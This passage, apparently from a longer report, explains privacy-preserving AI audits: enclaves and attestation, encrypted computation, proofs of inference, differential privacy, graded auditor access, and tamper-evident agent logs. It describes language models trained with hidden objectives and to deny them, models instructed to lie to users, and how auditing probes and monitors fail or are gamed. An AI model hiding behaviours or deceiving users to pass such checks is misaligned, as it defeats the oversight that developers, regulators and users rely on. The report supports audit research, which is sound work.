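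The technical tools are valuable because they let someone verify a calculation on data they cannot see. Without them, verification can require giving up some privacy. A tax auditor, for example, has to read a company's accounts to verify them, and so learns a great deal that has nothing to do with tax.

### A credit audit from start to finish

Suppose a credit agency decided 10,000 applications this year, 2,000 of them from people aged 60 or over. An auditor wants to know whether the agency's model treats older applicants worse. The agency does not want to reveal the model or its customers' records.

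1. The auditor and the agency agree on the calculation. A program will work out the acceptance rate for each age group, then run the older applicants through the model again with their age set to 45 and everything else unchanged.
2. The agency publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and another of its records, so that it cannot swap either one later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor writes the program and tries it on made-up records in the same format. The agency checks that the program releases only the agreed totals, and both sides sign it.
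4. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, loads the program. Both sides check remotely that it has loaded the version they signed.
5. The agency sends the model and the records to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them and compares them with the published fingerprints.
6. The program runs, adds a little random noise to each total to protect individual customers, and releases the totals. The enclave then deletes everything else.

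Without the noise, the results might be:

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 80% |
| 60 or over | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| 60 or over, with age set to 45 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |

The older group's acceptance rate is 75% of the younger group's, which is below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning sign. The last row shows that the model's use of age accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points between the groups. The model refused at least 300 older people whom it would have accepted had they been 45. The remaining 5 points come from other differences between the groups, such as income, and the auditor would need another test to judge whether those are a fair reason for refusal.

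The auditor can count these 300 cases without seeing a single customer's record.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check what software the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key tied to the chip. The auditor and the agency compare this fingerprint with the one for the program they agreed on, and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The agency sends the data only after both checks pass.

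This proves that a genuine chip loaded the agreed program. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running AI safety benchmarks in enclaves, acknowledges that both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also have to trust that the fingerprint covers everything that could affect the program.

That second assumption failed in a system built for WhatsApp to summarise messages inside enclaves without letting Meta, which built it, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues the security firm found before launch, eight of them high-severity. The system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added code to record every message while the attestation still looked valid. The attestation reports also had no timestamp or random value from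 the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of enclaves, but expects other systems to have similar flaws. An auditor who plans to rely on an enclave should therefore have someone try to break it first.

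Enclaves slow a model only modestly. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activations. Most of the difference came from a slow mode that the recording tool requires, so better tools could reduce it. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the tests, but they also report the unfavourable figures.

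### Computation on encrypted data

An enclave has to decrypt the data before using it. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with data that stay encrypted until the result is ready. Suppose the credit agency does not record its applicants' ethnicity, but a national statistics office has that information:

1. The office writes a 1 for each applicant from a minority and a 0 for everyone else. It encrypts each number separately and sends the list to the agency.
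2. The agency cannot read the numbers, but it can add up the encrypted ones for the people it refused. It also adds a freshly encrypted zero, to disguise which numbers it used.
3. The office decrypts the total, which is the number of minority applicants whom the agency refused, and gives it to the auditor.

The agency does not learn anyone's ethnicity, and the office does not learn whom the agency refused. However, the procedure does not prove that the agency added the right numbers. The agency could leave out half of its refusals, so the auditor must either trust it or ask for a separate proof.

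In secure multi-party computation, a related method, several organisations each hold a scrambled piece of the data and calculate the result together. Each has to trust that not too many of the others will secretly pool their pieces. Trask and colleagues explain that this method needs less computing than homomorphic encryption but many more messages.

Adding encrypted numbers is quick, but running a language model on them is slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token input, using one high-end graphics chip. The model is about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.1, and the input was no longer than a short paragraph. Credit models are usually much smaller than either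 language model, so encrypted audits are more realistic for them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agency could use one to prove that the model with the published fingerprint accepts 60% of the older applicants in the committed records. The auditor would not need to trust a chip manufacturer.

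To create the proof, the agency's software turns the calculation into a huge set of equations, each of which holds only if one step follows correctly from earlier ones. The software commits to all the intermediate values, then has to answer random challenges that combine many of the equations. If any step is wrong, the answers will almost certainly fail to match. Random masking keeps the auditor from learning the values. The auditor still has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it.

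*FairZK* (2025) proves the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saves time by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the inputs, instead of proving thousands of individual decisions. The result is a mathematical measure of the model's fairness, not the acceptance rates of real customers.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users cannot currently tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, addresses this. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a cheaper rival method, gives times for FlashProve, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026)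 gives them for an older system, zkLLM. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a third system:

| System | Model | What it proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds | About 21 seconds |
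| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The tests covered different tasks, so the times are not directly comparable, but they show that proofs for large models are now possible. The proofs are still expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

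FlashProve and Sable also replace the original model with a whole-number version. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that can vary with the software and with how the computer groups requests, and a proof requires one exact answer. In one test, Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version does not cover the original, so the company has to serve the whole-number version to users.

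### Differential privacy

Even totals can expose individuals. Suppose the auditor asks how many people over 60 the agency refused, and the answer is 800. The auditor then asks the same question but leaves out Anna's street, and the answer is 799. If Anna is the only applicant over 60 on her street, the auditor now knows that the agency refused her.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is chosen in advance. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and the usual method changes a simple count by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases.

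The added noise hardly matters for a count of 1,200 acceptances, but it can make a count of 5 useless. The main drawback of this method is therefore lost accuracy, especially for small groups. An auditor who wanted separate results for older women with disabilities, for example, might get mostly noise. Each further question also reduces privacy, so someone has to set a limit on the total loss and keep track of it.

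Customers still have to trust whoever adds the noise, so it helps to add it inside an enclave. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post, Google combines noise and an enclave in its Recorder phone app. An AI model in the enclave analyses how people use the app, and Google publishes a noisy chart with ε = 1.

### Pilots with platforms and AI developers

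The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that manages this kind of shared calculation. Bluemke and colleagues describe a 2023 plan to use it in a project under the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. The partners were Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. Civil society researchers would use PySyft to audit the two companies' recommender systems, which choose what users see. Because this was only a plan, it does not show what such audits can discover.

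OpenMined then tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the 2024 test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, of which the computers needed only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and had nothing secret to protect. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide.

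In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished prompts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

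*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the prompts to a student who has seen the exam questions in advance. Previously, the main protections against this were contracts and promises not to keep logs. The pilot used an enclave instead, but it ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on attestation to protect their questions from the company that owned both the model and the data centre. A test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

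These pilots needed the companies' consent. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or measures to reduce them.

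A platform can object that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025 and allow the regulator to require a secure processing environment. Researchers can typically study records there without taking copies away, which reduces the copy problem. However, they may still see the records, so this approach offers less input privacy than the credit audit.

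### How a company could pass the audit and still discriminate

In the credit audit, the agency knows its past applications before it commits to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can produce a model that scores over 99% on them but below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography still works as designed in such a case, because the committed model does pass the agreed test. Six of the nine published audit methods examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

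Their remedy is to test each model on data that are independent of the model and its training data. After requiring the agency to commit to its model, the auditor could test it on applications that arrive later. The agency must not learn those applications and reuse them to prepare for the next audit.

Auditing a model does not protect customers if the agency makes its decisions with a different one. The fingerprint links the audit to a file, but Anna cannot tell whether that file produced her refusal. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a user's result came from the registered one. The agency could supply that evidence by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each decision or, with less computation, by running the model in an enclave and letting customers check the attestation.

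The auditor could check past decisions more simply by collecting refusal and acceptance letters from a random sample of customers and having the enclave test whether the committed model gives the same results. If 5% of all the letters contradicted the model, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one contradictory letter.

Proofs for chatbots leave similar gaps. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that a reply cut short would still pass. If the company had removed a warning about forwarding addresses from the end of the tenant's answer, she could receive a valid proof and never know. A proof also would not show whether the model had the law right.

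The hardest problem is choosing the question. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that people have to specify these calculations formally. An auditor who can read the records might notice that refusals cluster in one neighbourhood and investigate. In the credit audit, the program would return only the agreed totals for age, which would not reveal that pattern. The post discusses putting a trusted language model inside the enclave to examine the material for the auditor. That would allow more open-ended questions, but the auditor would have to trust the language model, which is the recursive oversight problem again.

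Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can enforce a bad arrangement as precisely as a good one, and that one should always ask "ideal for whom?" A company that can veto the auditor's program can stop the audit from examining its worst practices, so the regulator or the people affected should have a say in what the program measures. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the crucial comparison was between families with and without a migration background, which the tax authorities had little reason to propose.

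## Access levels for auditors, and experiments on what each level adds

An auditor can test only the parts of a system that the company gives access to. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed standard levels of access, so that companies and auditors could agree on terms in advance and readers could judge how far to trust an audit's conclusions. Both groups expect auditors with more access to find more, and experiments support this for some questions but not others.

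### The argument that outputs are not enough

Both proposals build on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues that argued against relying on black-box access. At the time, outside auditors of leading AI systems had little other access, and some companies did not want to give them more. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than access to its source code.

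Their main objection is the problem of generality, which is that queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare replies to conservative and liberal users, but even if the replies don't differ, the chatbot might pander in conversations the auditor didn't test. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to predict users' politics from the model's activations. If every method the auditor tries fails, the model probably does not represent the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence, although a better method might still find the information.

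Casper and colleagues also list things that auditors can do only with deeper access:

- Search for failures efficiently. Gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output, guide software towards inputs that make the model misbehave. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the results.
- Look for suppressed abilities. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, can bring back harmful abilities that the company tried to remove.
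- Test components separately. A chatbot that declines a request may have refused by itself, or a filter may have blocked its answer.
- Trace problems to their source. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples knows which biases to test for.

None of this requires a company to hand over its model. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

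Cen and Alur point out that black-box tests do not depend on a model's inner workings, so an auditor can run the same test on very different systems and compare the results.

### Grading access to the model, information and time

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill this gap. They are concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They grade not only access to the model but also the information that comes with it and the time auditors have:

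| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several versions, the chain of thought, and the ability to switch filters off | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions, the main safeguards, and the company's assertions about its own tests | The company's detailed test methods and its settings for tools and data access | A breakdown of the training data, full test reports and the filters' thresholds |
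| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What it supports | Basic assurance that the model has no obvious dangers | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The most accurate estimates, including of hidden abilities |
| When it might be enough | A minor update or a low-risk model | A model with significantly greater capabilities | A major advance, when the decision to release depends on the result |

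Access Level 1 is black-box access, but it gives the auditor much more than the tenant gets from her chatbot. The auditor sees the raw chain of thought and can test multiple versions of the model, including one that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to write malicious code, testing the version without this training can show whether the model is unable to write it or has only been trained to refuse.

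The 20 working days come from the code of practice. Charnock and colleagues cite cases in which outside evaluators had a week or less. With so little time, auditors have to rely on existing tests and may be unable to repeat one that went wrong, so they may underestimate what a model can do.

A company that cannot give auditors more time can partly compensate by giving them deeper access. For example, an auditor who sees only outputs might have to ask a question hundreds of times to estimate how often the model answers correctly. An auditor who also sees word probabilities can get a steadier estimate from far fewer attempts. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. If a secret phrase makes a model misbehave, an auditor without access to the model's internals may never find the phrase, even with all the training data.

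Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They think leading companies could already provide Access Level 2 safely, but they knew of no outside evaluation that had white-box access to a closed model. They drew the levels from existing research, company practice, the code and discussions with experts, and did not test whether auditors at a higher level find more.

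### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor with complete access to one model could still be badly wrong about the company that built it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public chatbot while a riskier version runs inside the company.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the chatbot a new tool after the audit.
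- The model is safe in a chat window but dangerous in software that lets it take a long series of actions.
- The company protects its public service well but its weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see records that have little to do with any single model, such as incident reports, minutes of meetings, records of how the company used its computers, and the logs behind its decisions. Auditors would also interview staff. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence a reader can have in the result:

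| Level | Time | Access | Example of a claim it supports | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, the scores the model gives to possible next words, and a few internal documents | Auditors found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
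| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Auditors repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data and authority to examine anything | The company has made no secret training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
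| AAL-4 | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, checks on hardware and several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely take its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most deception. AAL-4 is for situations in which trusting the company at all would be too risky, such as checking that American and Chinese developers are complying with an international agreement.

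Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates are rough. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which could gain business if companies had to commission more thorough audits. This is a reason to look for independent evidence.

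The two sets of levels do not match. The model's scores for possible next words are available at AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box access, which they associate with Access Level 2. "A level 1 audit" could therefore mean two different things, so readers need to know exactly what the auditors saw. Casper and colleagues had already concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without this information.

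### Finding a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment on auditors' access, described by Anthropic researchers in 2025, teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. The researchers report that a team with access to the weights and the training data found it, while the team limited to black-box access did not.

This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is one result about one model. Since the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the outcome which of them mattered. A company deciding what to share would want to know, because sharing training data carries different risks from sharing weights.

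In a much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

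With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. It did best with three tools that also work from outside the model:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text instead of answering a user, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

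These tools helped only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on others they made little difference or lowered it. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

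Internals may still be useful to auditors despite this result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, could not distinguish useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. A stronger agent or a human specialist might have done better. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, which the successful team in Anthropic's game may have needed.

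The results show that the distinction between black-box and white-box access only crudely describes what auditors need. Users of an ordinary chat window cannot prefill an answer or request raw text completion. A company could offer auditors both options without revealing anything about its weights, and in this test they were more useful than access to the activations.

Auditors can also look for hidden behaviours by fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that doing this with a small, fixed set of examples exposed hidden behaviours even when the researchers did not know what normally triggered them. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods. It would help with the secret-phrase problem, and Access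 Level 2 already includes fine-tuning.

### How Goyal and colleagues compared access with other resources

Companies tend to resist giving more access, but they might agree to more queries, and an auditor can buy more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far these resources can stand in for one another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied three things:

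- access, from the model's outputs alone to all the hidden layers they tested (a neural network computes its answer in a series of layers, and the hidden ones lie between the input and the output);
- data, meaning the number of queries or conversations the auditor can use;
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points and data, for three kinds of audit.

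### Estimating unfair treatment

In the fairness audits, each probe estimated the gap in how a model treats two groups. If a credit model accepts 80% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones, the gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. An auditor who estimates 0.17 for this credit model has an error of 0.03.

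The experiments used 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, trained on artificial data. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor could estimate it by counting outputs, and seeing the model's internals would not change the count. In the credit example, the standard error of the estimate would be about 9 percentage points with 50 younger and 50 older applicants, and about 0.9 points with 5,000 of each.

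The benefit of computing power is less certain. Counting needs almost none, and the smallest probes were severely limited when they had many queries to process, because their hidden layers were only one or two units wide. Part of the improvement from larger probes may therefore reflect the experiment's design rather than auditors' need for more computing power.

A study with real patient data also suggests that auditors can find many flaws through queries alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, and others treated a known risk factor as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and did not know that anyone had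 planted flaws, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

In a separate comparison on two models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a mathematical description of how each model worked. Its descriptions accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the models' predictions with queries alone and 95.1% with the weights. This comparison included only six audits with weights, and it cannot show whether weights would help to find flaws.

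The 69 successes give a regulator only limited reassurance. When the flaw affected a group of patients, that group made up 6% to 13% of the total, so a flaw that affects one patient in 10,000 might be much harder to find. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms, so someone has to test each report on the model before acting on it. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but very small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all.

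### Detecting falsified answers

Query-based audits assume the company gives honest answers. For their second task, Goyal and colleagues studied a company that cheats. The auditor sends Anna's details, but the company runs a similar applicant's details through its model and reports the result as Anna's. It chooses an applicant who gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence, so nothing looks unusual.

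The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 is perfect. AUROC is not the percentage of answers the probe classifies correctly.

With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probes scored about 0.50, however many queries they had and however large they were. A refusal looks the same whoever's details produced it. Deeper access helped, though not at every step:

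| What the auditor could also see | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The raw score behind the decision | 0.08 |
| The last hidden layer, closest to the output | 0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| The first hidden layer, closest to the input | 0.05 |

The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains details about the applicant that later layers discard. Together, these gains raise the average score to only about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which barely beat chance at any level of access. Scores improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model.

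How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the company simply swapped in the most similar applicant who had the opposite result. Such applicants tend to be borderline cases, so their raw scores were close to zero. The probe detected the cheating almost perfectly from those scores alone.

The classifiers were again small and artificial, with five inputs each, so these figures may not hold for a large language model. As a simpler defence, the auditor can rerun the committed model on Anna's details in a secure enclave, as in the credit audit, and compare the results.

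### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). A user asks each model whether a simple statement is true. In some conversations, the model has hidden instructions to deceive the user. For example, when a user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions, and must classify whether the reply is a lie.

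On average, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data helped most when the auditor had no access to hidden layers, but it did not fully make up for the lack of access. With 100 conversations and one hidden layer, the probes scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, even though in the second case they could also use the probabilities the model gave to its words.

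That comparison is an average over four models that differ a great deal. The scores below come from the largest probes:

| Model | 3,000 conversations, text only | 3,000 conversations, text and word probabilities | 100 conversations, with one hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
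| Llama | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The hidden layer's advantage over extra data comes mostly from Qwen. The two were equally good for Gemma, and extra data worked better for Mistral. For all four models, auditors did best with both. A regulator who set an access rule after studying only Qwen would conclude that internals are essential, even though more conversations might reasonably be enough for Gemma.

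More computing power made little difference. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes had learned from. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67:

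| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a wrong answer to a user who states a harmful purpose | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | No data |
| Claiming not to know the answer to such a user's question | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | No data |
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.81 | No data | No data | 0.79 |

For Llama and Mistral, the probes were no better than chance at detecting deliberately wrong answers. More access sometimes lowered the scores. On this kind of lie, Llama's score was 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers. When the probes had access to hidden layers, training on more conversations also tended to lower scores on new kinds of lie, by about 0.02 on average.

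A likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that has instructions to lie. The probe never reads those instructions, but they affect the activations it does read. Consistent with this, Llama's score dropped least when it misdescribed its own character, a task in which the hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie. A chatbot that misleads the tenant about its sources would probably have no such instructions, so a probe like this could miss the lie.

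An auditor who reports that a lie detector scored 0.99 needs to state which lies it was tested on. Otherwise, readers may assume that deep access lets the auditor detect lies of any kind.

### What this means for fixed levels

A fixed access level bundles kinds of access that are useful for different purposes. A lie detector for Qwen needs activations from one hidden layer near the output. Charnock and colleagues describe access to some activations as grey-box, but their list for Access Level 2 does not include any. An auditor following the list would have to ask for Access Level 3, which adds gradients, detailed training data and the thresholds of the safety filters. A company might well refuse that request even if it would have agreed to share a single layer.

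It makes more sense to decide which claim the audit should test before choosing the access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate this way, trading one resource for another where the evidence allows it. If a company offers 100,000 queries instead of access to its model's internals, an auditor measuring a gap in acceptance rates should probably accept, but one who suspects falsified answers should not, because in the experiment no number of queries helped a probe that saw only the decisions.

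The evidence for such trades is still limited. Two of Goyal and colleagues' three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third, lie detection, used a single benchmark of mostly simple statements. Better probes might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are a lower limit on what auditors can do. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, or let the auditor choose each query based on earlier answers, as a human investigator would.

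These experiments also did not test access to a company's records and staff, which accounts for much of the difference between AAL-1 and the higher levels. The case for such access does not depend on scores, because examining one model, however thoroughly, will not reveal another that the company has not mentioned. To find that other model, auditors would need to compare the company's computer use with its declared training runs, or speak to someone who worked on the model.

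Fixed levels are still useful as a minimum, because a company negotiating each audit from scratch could offer as little as possible every time. Auditors also need a way to request more access when they find something suspicious. For example, an auditor doing a simple fairness audit may notice that a few answers contradict one another, and then need the raw scores or a chance to run the model independently. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation for disputes over such requests. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

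## Audit logs that show whether they were altered

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's logs, but someone could edit the logs before the auditors arrive. Cryptographic methods can detect such edits with little computation.

Suppose the housing charity turns its chatbot into an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent emails the tenant's landlord to demand the whole deposit, on the grounds that his time for claiming deductions has run out. He actually has nine days left, and he complains. The charity must find out what went wrong, and the landlord has reason to doubt its account.

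### What the log should record

To reconstruct the mistake, an investigator would need:

- the inputs, meaning the tenant's question and the pages the agent retrieved;
- the versions of the model and of the software around it;
- the charity's standing instructions to the agent;
- each tool call and its result, such as the count of days since she moved out;
- the outputs, including the email as the landlord received it;
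- any human approval, with the approver's identity and what they saw;
- the time of each event.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The complete text the model received, which combines the instructions and retrieved pages, is usually lost after the request unless someone logs it. The weights and training data last much longer, but usually only the developer has them, so the charity can't examine them.

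The model version matters because the developer may change or retire the model before anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a regulator who has transcripts of an AI assistant's harmful advice, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. They call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between each behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Proofs of inference such as Anthropic's FlashProve could supply part of that link, but they take a lot of computation.

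Two designs from 2026 show how much logs can differ. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype and the tests run on it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. In the table, "hash" means that the log stores a short code instead of the content itself.

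| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sources retrieved, with hashes, and earlier tool results | Optional hash |
| Versions | Hashes of the agent's code, tools and add-ons | Agent version; the model's name is optional |
| Instructions | Version of the safety policy in force | Hash of the agent's settings, recommended for the first entry |
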